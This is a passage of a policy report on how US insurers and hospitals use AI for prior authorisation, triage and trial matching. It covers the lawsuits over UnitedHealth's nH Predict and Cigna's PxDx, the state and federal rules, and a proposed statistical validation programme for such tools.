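The insurers reported all of this themselves. An insurer has little reason to claim falsely that it does not test for bias, so the 21 "no" answers are fairly good evidence of a gap. The 63 "yes" answers are weaker evidence, because the published survey contains no test results and a company that had tested only a marketing model could truthfully answer yes. Similarly, a company that documents its models' accuracy may have found it to be poor.

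Companies also seem to have read some questions differently. In answer to a general question about prior authorisation, only 18 companies reported having AI in use, although 29 reported using it for approvals on individual policies alone. Several written answers are repeated word for word, which suggests that some of the 93 companies belong to the same group.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict is a prediction tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Potter, a critic of private insurers, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities. Nothing in the court's orders suggests that it is a language model. The lawsuit mainly concerns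 decisions to stop paying for a stay that had already begun.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool's predictions override doctors' judgement. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, though the target may have applied to an average over many patients.

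The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records UnitedHealth's reply that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise", because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It also records that Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with its members. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

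The case therefore depends on who or what decided to deny coverage, and either side could win regardless of how many denials were medically wrong.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and use, the savings the company expected on post-acute care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may learn what staff were told to do with the predictions but will struggle to test whether the predictions were accurate.

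The court has yet to decide whether the plaintiffs can represent all affected members. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for that stage, and Georgetown Law lists no ruling on the question among the major filings up to 18 September. In August, the two sides were still arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add. The defence concerns the plaintiffs' theory, set out in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), that members overpaid for their policies. Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

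### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The name suggests that the software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim justifies the procedure. The lawsuit is about claims for payment, not requests for pre-authorisation.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and nothing in the filings indicates that it is a language model. If PxDx only compares codes with a fixed list, it would not have counted as AI in the commissioners' survey, because the survey's definition excludes fixed rules.

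The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, the physicians denied about one claim a second. Cigna denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. He accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to complain about PxDx, apparently because Cigna's evidence showed that the software had not handled their claims. Patients can rarely tell which software processed a claim, so others may also sue over software that did not handle theirs.

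A fourth plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, shows that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses would testify once for both this case and a second PxDx lawsuit in Connecticut. Both sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true.

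### Where "90%" and "16 times higher" come from

The complaint against UnitedHealth, as quoted in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), alleges that the company relied on "an AI model that Defendants know has a 90 percent error rate". Potter traces this number to appeals. Patients won about 90% of the appeals they made, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

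At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The appealed cases are too few and too selective to show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The 90% also describes UnitedHealth's decisions, not the tool's output. Finding the tool's error rate would require comparing its predicted stays with the number of days that patients needed. A high reversal rate does not point to AI in particular either, since Medicare Advantage plans reversed 80.7% of all appealed denials in 2024, across all services.

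*Refusal of Recovery*, a report published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Humana's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2022 was more than 16 times its denial rate for all prior-authorisation requests.

The figure compares one type of care with all types at a single insurer. It does not compare AI with human reviewers, or show that AI caused the gap. Large gaps also exist where nH Predict is not used. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, more than eight times their overall rate of 7.7%. UnitedHealth has submitted evidence to the Minnesota court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

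The Senate report also found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. nH Predict may not explain the increase, because UnitedHealth adopted it together with naviHealth's services, and the pandemic may have changed which patients needed such care. A better test would compare nursing facilities, where naviHealth uses the tool, with rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where it does not. If denials rose much more in the nursing facilities, that would suggest the tool contributed.

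### Possible benefits and the insurers' case

Mello and colleagues at Stanford see benefits as well as risks in these tools. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Automating the clear approvals could spare many patients a wait and free reviewers for difficult cases.

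AI could also prevent some denials. Insurers often rely on summaries written by clinic staff without medical training, and AI could help those staff find and attach the right evidence. It could also make denials easier to contest by drafting appeals, which might discourage insurers from issuing poorly justified ones.

Insurers' claims staff may not notice when the software is wrong. While assessing tools at Stanford's hospitals, Mello and colleagues found that some of the people who prepare insurance requests knew very little about how generative AI works or where it fails. The researchers suspect the same is true of claims staff, who often lack time and clinical training.

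They also describe how AI could entrench denials. Suppose a clinic uses a tool that predicts which appeals will succeed. If the insurer starts rejecting more appeals, the tool will learn to predict failure, the clinic will appeal less often, and the insurer will have less reason to change. Doctors may not know that AI was involved. Only 11 of the 48 insurers that answered the question in the commissioners' survey told doctors when they used it.

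Insurers argue that AI makes decisions faster and more consistent while people remain responsible for denials. In the survey, one insurer wrote that its staff keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over any clinical decision to refuse or reduce care. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds.

Norman and Tahir report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives at nearly every major health insurer have told investment analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. The savings could come from less paperwork or from paying for less care. Insurers have the data to show which it is, but Mello told Stanford Health Policy that they have not shared the information that would support their claims.

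### Which rules apply

The rules depend on the type of insurance. The table is based on KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), which describes the law as of spring 2026.

| Type of plan | Who must review a denial | Rules specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional, if the denial is about medical necessity | Software must take the patient's individual circumstances into account |
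| Medicaid managed care | A person with appropriate expertise | None in federal regulations |
| Private insurance under state law | A licensed clinician, in some states | Vary by state |
| Plans that employers fund themselves | Nobody specific, but the review must be "full and fair" | None, and most state insurance laws do not apply |

In 2024, federal regulators proposed further protections against biased AI in Medicare Advantage, but left them out of the final rule. The deadlines that took effect in January 2026, 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others, apply whether or not an insurer uses AI. They may encourage insurers to automate, but they set no standard for accuracy.

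State laws differ in how much they restrict insurers' use of AI. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, so software may still recommend a denial that a person then accepts. Texas bars AI from making such denials at all. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes the Texas law as limiting AI to administrative support and fraud detection. California requires a licensed physician or other competent clinician to make the decision and requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors and the state.

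Most of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. Insurers may still be able to automate denials for other reasons, such as a missing document or a treatment the policy excludes. This gap could be large, since medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons for denied claims in KFF's figures on marketplace plans.

An even larger gap affects people with insurance through their jobs. Most are in plans that their employers fund themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. The US Department of Labor has not explained what a "full and fair" review means when an insurer uses AI. It did sue one large claims administrator over automatic bulk denials, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. Patients can also sue under ERISA, as the Cigna plaintiffs did. The department and patients can therefore challenge some automated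 denials under existing law, but only after someone has noticed them.

In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. His administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general powers to protect consumers. KFF says it is unclear which state protections would survive. Medicare Advantage members would keep their federal rule on AI, but people with state-regulated private insurance have no equivalent federal rule.

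### Whether human review must be shown to work

None of the rules above requires an insurer to measure how many wrongful denials its human reviewers catch. Mello and colleagues point out that the Medicare Advantage rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring they meet the AI standards. California's accuracy reviews cover the software, but not whether human reviewers would notice its mistakes.

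Even in the plaintiffs' account of the Cigna case, physicians issued the denials. A physician who signed one a second could issue 3,600 in an hour, and every one might satisfy a law that merely required a physician's decision. The alleged target at naviHealth raises a similar concern, because a reviewer who risks discipline for departing from a prediction has little freedom to correct it.

An insurer could object that extra checks would cost money and slow decisions. The cost is a fair objection to checking every file, but a sample would be enough. An insurer could also object that regulators have never demanded such proof from reviewers who work without AI. This is less persuasive, because if a regulator lets software recommend denials on the grounds that a clinician will catch its mistakes, the safety of the arrangement depends on how many the clinician catches.

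Some of the evidence would be easy to collect. One insurer in the commissioners' survey described monitoring how long decisions take, to detect staff who rely too heavily on AI. Very short times would be strong evidence of a superficial review, although long times would not prove that a review was good. An insurer could also count how often reviewers reject a recommended denial. A rate near zero could mean either that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers nearly always defer to it, so an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of files to tell which.

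Mello and colleagues suggest removing the software's influence instead. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without seeing an AI summary or recommended denial. AI would save less time under this approach, and regulators would still need a way to verify the attestations.

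## Validation needed before deployment

Insurers can comply with the rules on human review without knowing how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch. Medical device makers must supply more evidence, but device law covers only some of the tools used for trial matching, triage and pre-authorisation. No regulator appears to have published a complete programme of tests for any of these three uses.

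### What the law already covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the final guidance on which tools for health professionals do not count. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives four conditions for exemption:

- The tool does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
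- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct what they do.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that suggests ESI levels could meet the condition on signals, because FDA generally treats vital signs taken at a single visit as ordinary medical information. It would probably fail the condition on independent checking. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that people rely more on automated advice when they must act quickly, because they have no time to weigh other information. The guidance's examples of devices include software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

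The FDA still hasn't defined a "time-critical" decision, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). An Emergency Severity Index (ESI) tool is used both to recognise a possible heart attack, which must qualify, and to separate level 4 patients from level 5, which might not.

Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if the decision is not urgent. However, FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions, and the guidance adds no detail on consumer tools. The closest example to trial matching appears to be software that tells a clinician that a patient belongs to the approved population for a cancer drug. FDA exempts this software if the clinician can check the reasons. Prior authorisation software probably falls outside device law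 because it concerns payment. Congress also excluded software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", though an insurer is not a health care facility.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", according to *Essential Services Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, which may cover a public insurer's approvals. For private health insurance, it includes only risk assessment and pricing. The European Commission says that software that only suggests who should assess an application is not high-risk under the public services heading.

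| Use | US device law | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Trial matching for clinicians | Probably exempt if they can check the reasons | Not named |
| Triage in an emergency department | Probably a device | Named |
| Symptom advice at home | A device in principle, but enforcement is uncertain | Unclear |
| Prior authorisation | Probably not covered | Possibly, for public insurers |

A trial-matching tool could still be high-risk in the EU if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* mentions risk management and registration among the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI built into regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according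 to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. If a European hospital buys a triage model today, the high-risk duties will therefore not apply for about a year, although medical device law may already apply.

### What FDA is considering

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that formal policy may be months or years away.

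The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would set the amount of evidence by how strongly a tool directs action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's example of a tool that advises people whether to go to hospital with chest pain. The tool would need strong evidence even though it only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not change that. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors.

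The paper lists five ways to confirm that a device works in practice after laboratory-style tests: past patient data, live use with the output hidden, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

### Reporting standards

Three checklists cover how researchers should report studies of these tools. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) applies to studies of language models in healthcare, including tests on past records. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to the first small-scale use of decision-support software with real patients, and covers how staff used the tool and what safety problems arose. CONSORT-AI (2020) applies to randomised trials, for which researchers should give the software version, explain how people used its output, and analyse its errors.

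Researchers could use TRIPOD-LLM and CONSORT-AI for all three decisions. DECIDE-AI suits trial matching and triage better than pre-authorisation because it was written for clinical decisions.

None of the checklists sets a minimum standard of performance, so a researcher can follow one fully while reporting on a poor tool or measuring the wrong thing. Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *The Daily Dose*, followed TRIPOD-LLM when they studied software that emails radiotherapy staff at three Mayo Clinic campuses a summary of each patient and a list of possible trials. They surveyed staff a month after launch, and 55 of 110 replied. About 55% agreed that the software helped them find eligible patients, but some commented that it often suggested trials whose criteria the patient did not meet. The survey could not measure how many suitable trials the software missed, because the staff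 could not have known about them.

### A programme in seven steps

The table lists the tests in order and gives the basis for each. "Published" means existing guidance on methods recommends the test, "proposed" means it appears in FDA's discussion paper, and "inferred" means it follows from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the intended use, the cost ratio and the pass marks | Published, except the cost ratio (inferred) |
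| Test on local records | Published |
| Run a silent trial | Published |
| Run a controlled trial with staff | Published as a method; requiring it for triage and for denials is inferred |
| Release in stages | Inferred |
| Monitor live use | Proposed; the numerical limits below are inferred |
| Retest after any change of model or prompt | Proposed |

A hospital should define the intended use in writing: who will see the output, for which patients, and what they will do with it. The definition should be specific enough to test, such as "suggests an ESI level for walk-in adults after the nurse has entered one" rather than "helps with triage". The people affected should then agree how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which determines the threshold for acting. McKinney and colleagues recommend setting pass marks before the study and locking the model's version. The hospital should also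 freeze the prompt, the settings and any guidelines or policies the model looks up.

The hospital should test the model on local records from consecutive patients, so that nobody can choose convenient cases. The records should include only the information available when staff made the decision. For example, a note that mentions antibiotics reveals the answer to a model that is supposed to detect sepsis. The hospital should run each case several times and choose the threshold using different patients from those used for the final score. It should also check whether changing one detail about a patient changes the model's output.

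The tool needs a **silent trial**, in which it runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. This reveals problems that testing on stored records misses, such as late notes, missing laboratory results, outages, slow answers at busy times, and more alarms per shift than staff could handle. The tool doesn't influence care during the trial, so patients' later outcomes still reflect ordinary care.

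Hiding the tool's output from staff during validation creates an ethical problem if the tool flags something they missed. A clinician outside the treating team could watch for the most serious disagreements and step in after recording both ratings. In trial matching, the team can finish its own list before looking at the tool's, so no patient has to lose a trial option.

The tool needs a controlled trial with staff before deployment. Randomising individual patients may not work, because a nurse who has seen the tool's advice on one patient may rate the next one differently. The hospital can randomise whole shifts, departments or reviewers instead. Patients on the same shift tend to resemble each other, so this design needs more of them. The usual multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per shift and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 patients per shift and a ρ of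 only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

A hospital or insurer can release a tool in stages, starting at one site and limiting the tool to the less dangerous kind of change. A triage tool could raise a patient's urgency rating but not lower it, an insurer's tool could approve requests but not deny them, and a matching tool could add trials to a list people have already compiled. These limits don't prevent every harm. Nurses may look less carefully if they expect the tool to catch emergencies, and too many raised ratings will lengthen the queue.

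**Retesting after changes.** The supplier of the underlying model may update it without involving the hospital or the device maker. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers could use contracts and technical controls to detect such updates. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of cases every night, which would show that something had changed but not whether patients were at risk.

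A hospital can compare a new version of the system with the old one by running both on 1,000 stored cases. If they disagree on 40, clinicians need to review only those 40 to decide which version is better. The hospital should first run the old version twice to see how many answers differ by chance. It should also retest after a change to the prompt or coverage policy, or a switch to a cheaper reasoning setting.

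### How many emergencies a test needs

To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a hospital needs to test a triage tool on about 300 emergencies and find no misses. If the tool's true miss rate were p, its chance of catching all n emergencies in a test would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses. If 2% of visits are emergencies, finding 300 takes 15,000 visits, or three months in a department with 60,000 visits a year.

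A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires no misses in 300 emergencies. The hospital can instead plan a larger test that allows some misses.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to rule out a 1% miss rate | Visits, if 2% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 23,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 775 | 38,750 |

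Even with three misses allowed, the tool with a 0.5% miss rate would pass only about 46% of the time. The hospital must choose the row before the test starts, because the 95% no longer holds if it extends the test after each miss until the tool passes.

The same numbers apply to each group of patients that the hospital wants to check separately. If a group accounts for a tenth of emergencies, collecting 300 emergencies in that group takes 3,000 emergencies overall, or 150,000 visits, which is two and a half years in the same department. Checking more groups also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. With ten groups and a true miss rate of 1% in each, there is a 40% chance that at least one group has no misses in 300 emergencies. Keeping that chance at 5% takes about 530 emergencies per group.

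Several hospitals can pool their cases to save time. A hospital can also search its old records for patients whose outcomes show that they were emergencies, and test the tool on those. The hospital would then also need a random sample of ordinary visits to measure false alarms. If one patient's notes are rewritten in 16 ways, the 16 versions still count as one emergency in the test.

A 1% limit is far stricter than current practice, since nurses at the Kaiser Permanente hospitals rated about a third of critically ill patients level 3 or less urgent. The limit makes sense for the worst errors, such as assigning level 5 to a patient who needs help to breathe. If only 0.5% of visits involve such patients, finding 300 of them would take about 60,000 visits.

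### Trial matching

The most important measure is how many suitable trials the tool misses. Fang and colleagues had clinicians label every trial at one site, which had only nine. Other sites listed up to 1,871, too many for a clinician to check for each patient.

Reviewing a random sample of rejected trials lets a site estimate how many suitable ones the matching tool missed. Suppose 100 patients are each compared with 200 trials, and the tool suggests ten per patient. Clinicians review all 1,000 suggestions and find that 600 are suitable. They then review a random 1,000 of the 19,000 rejected pairs and find five suitable ones. That rate of 0.5% implies about 95 missed matches across all 19,000, so the tool found about 86% of the suitable matches (600 out of 695). Because the estimate rests on five cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 73% to 95%. A site that wants a narrower range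 can concentrate the review on rejected trials for the patient's own disease, where most of the misses will be.

The reviewers should not see the tool's ranking. They should also record whether each trial was open to new patients on the day. The Illinois team refreshed its list of trials every week, but a trial can close between updates.

Wrong inclusions are easier to count than wrong exclusions because trial staff already record why patients fail screening. A site can compare the screening failure rate for patients suggested by the tool with the rate for other patients. It should also investigate each case where a patient enters a trial despite a safety exclusion.

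Enrolment is the outcome that matters to a trial's sponsor, and measuring it takes many patients. A new trial would need about 4,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in enrolment from 0.9% to 1.6%, roughly the difference in the heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham. That is nearly twice as many patients per group as the Mass General Brigham trial had.

To check fairness, a site should count patients from each group at every stage: eligible, flagged, contacted, consented and enrolled. The count of eligible patients has to come from the random review, because the tool's list leaves out the people it missed. If a group's share falls between "eligible" and "flagged", the cause is the software or the records, whereas a fall between "flagged" and "contacted" is more likely to come from how staff choose whom to call.

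### Triage

A triage trial should compare nurses who use the tool with nurses who do not. Four outcomes cover most of the possible harm:

- **Severe under-triage:** the share of patients needing a lifesaving intervention within an hour whose final rating was level 3 or below.
- **Time to treatment:** for example, the time from arrival to antibiotics for sepsis.
- **Deterioration:** collapse or unplanned transfer to intensive care while waiting, and the later outcomes of people who left before anyone saw them.
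- **Crowding:** the waiting times of everyone else, including patients whom the tool rated as less urgent.

Departments can measure crowding with data they already have. Ashour and El-Banna describe studies of remote triage that reported 15–40% shorter times to clinical assessment and a fall of 2 to 8 percentage points in the share of patients who left without being seen. They also call for trials at several hospitals and for calibration to be checked separately in each patient group.

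Comparing nurses with and without the tool takes more critically ill patients than ruling out a 1% miss rate. Suppose nurses alone rate 66% of critically ill patients as level 1 or 2, and the hospital wants to show that nurses with the tool are no more than five percentage points worse. The trial would need about 1,100 critically ill patients in each group with the usual settings (80% power and a one-sided 5% test). Randomising whole shifts would raise that number. Few hospitals could do this alone, so a developer that sells to many hospitals should organise the trial.

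A chatbot for use at home needs different evidence. Researchers need to have ordinary people describe symptoms to it in their own words, then check what those people do next. Trained actors are useful for testing whether the chatbot asks the right questions, but in the Oxford-led experiment, simulated patients did not predict well how real people would do. Developers could ask users for permission to contact them a few days later and to check hospital records. People who agree may differ from those who don't, but partial follow-up would still reveal some cases that developers now never hear about.

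### Prior authorisation

The central test of whether decisions were right is a blinded re-review. Clinicians with no stake in the outcome assess a random sample of requests without seeing the decision, the software's summary or its recommendation. They should assess each request twice, once on the documents the insurer had and once on the patient's full record. A difference between the two assessments suggests missing paperwork rather than bad judgement.

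Approvals and denials need separate samples. If an insurer denies 7.7% of requests, a random sample of 300 requests will contain only about 23 denials, too few to estimate how many were wrong.

Evaluators should measure pre-authorisation delay from the doctor's order to the insurer's final answer, including every resubmission. An insurer that answers each submission within seven days but asks for documents three times can meet the federal deadline while the patient waits a month.

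Insurers can look for abandoned care in their payment records. Someone should contact a sample of patients who have no claim for the requested treatment, or for a reasonable alternative, within 90 days and ask why. Some will have recovered or paid for the treatment themselves. Others will have given up, which appeals data won't show.

An insurer can test its human reviewers with planted errors. It can take past requests that independent clinicians judged necessary, attach a plausible but wrong recommendation to deny each one, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. No patient is affected, because the cases are already closed. The errors should resemble the software's actual mistakes, and some should be wrong approvals. If reviewers overturn 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 71% to 87%.

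Other reviewers should receive the same files with no recommendation. If 90% of them reach the right answer, compared with 80% of those who saw the wrong recommendation, the recommendation has caused about one reviewer in ten to make a mistake. Without this comparison, the insurer could not tell whether reviewers who made mistakes had deferred to the software or had found the cases difficult.

Clinics that use a language model to draft requests also need to check a sample of letters against the chart, statement by statement.

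### When to stop

The rules for when to stop using a system should be set before launch, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain problems away. The limits below are suggestions and do not come from any published standard.

| Use | Pause immediately if | Withdraw until retested if |
|---|---|---|
| Trial matching | A patient enters a trial despite a safety exclusion that the tool overlooked | The sampled review finds too many missed trials, overall or in one group |
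| Triage | The tool lowers the rating of a patient who then needs lifesaving treatment | Severe under-triage exceeds the monthly limit |
| Prior authorisation | A denial goes out without a clinician's decision | Wrongful denials exceed the agreed limit, or reviewers catch too few planted errors |

A monthly limit on severe under-triage has to allow for chance. Suppose a department sees 100 emergencies a month and accepts a 1% rate of severe under-triage, so it expects one case a month. If it withdraws the tool after four or more cases in a month, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the true rate rises to 4%, the rule will trigger in about 57% of months, so the department will usually find out within two months. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

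Staff must be able to work without the tool as soon as it stops. An emergency department that cuts triage training because the software does the work, or an insurer that dismisses its reviewers, can no longer switch the tool off safely.

### Who is responsible

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

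Developers should be responsible for anything that only they can see or change. A hospital cannot inspect the training data, and it may not learn of an update unless the developer announces it. Developers should therefore test each version, publish the results, give notice of changes and report serious errors to every customer. Covington notes that the FDA expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate it, even if another company supplies the underlying model.

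A developer can't know how complete a hospital's records are or how many beds it has, so the hospital has to test the tool locally, choose the threshold and monitor the results. It should also name a senior clinician who can switch the tool off without asking the supplier or the finance department. For trial matching, the site running the trial remains responsible for screening.

In prior authorisation, the insurer should be responsible for the whole process, including software it buys and contractors it hires. Someone else should choose the sample and re-review it, because an insurer saves money on every wrongful denial that nobody finds. State regulators could do this for the plans they oversee, and CMS for Medicare.

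### The cost of waiting

Long validation can harm patients by delaying a useful tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial products. Such a delay harms trial recruitment. Fang and colleagues cite figures showing that 22.7% of interventional cancer trials end early, about a third of them because of recruitment problems.

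Existing practice is also flawed, so AI tools should not have to be perfect. A triage tool that misses one emergency in five could still help a department where nurses alone miss one in three. But software errors can be more widespread than a person's. A model that underestimates the severity of asthma affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just those on one nurse's shifts.

Hospitals can compare the harm from delaying a tool with the harm from skipping its trial. In a department with 100 critically ill patients a month, suppose nurses alone rate 66 of them urgent enough. If a good tool would raise this to 80, a three-month trial in which nobody benefits leaves 42 patients rated too low whom the tool would have caught. If the tool instead lowers the number to 60, and the department takes three years to notice, 216 more patients are rated too low. With these numbers, the trial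 is worth the delay if the chance that the tool is harmful is above about 16% (42 out of 258), assuming that the trial would detect the harm. That much doubt seems reasonable for a tool that nobody has tested with nurses, but not for a minor update to one that has already passed a trial.

Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, argues that much of the evidence should be gathered after launch. A study before launch tests one version of the model on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring continues as the model and the patients change. FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the agency may need new legal powers to require such monitoring. Without them, a company could launch with less evidence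 and then monitor poorly.

Monitoring after launch won't reveal missed trials or most wrongful denials unless someone reviews a random sample of cases. Relaxing pre-launch tests would therefore be unsafe for tools that recommend denials or advise people at home, unless such sampling or follow-up is already in place and funded.

Lower-risk uses could start after local tests and a short silent trial, without waiting for the full validation programme. Examples include tools that remind a nurse to record a missing breathing rate, suggest extra clinical trials after a team has finished its own search, or approve requests that plainly meet the policy. The hospital or insurer could then collect evidence for the riskier uses while patients and staff already get some of the benefit.
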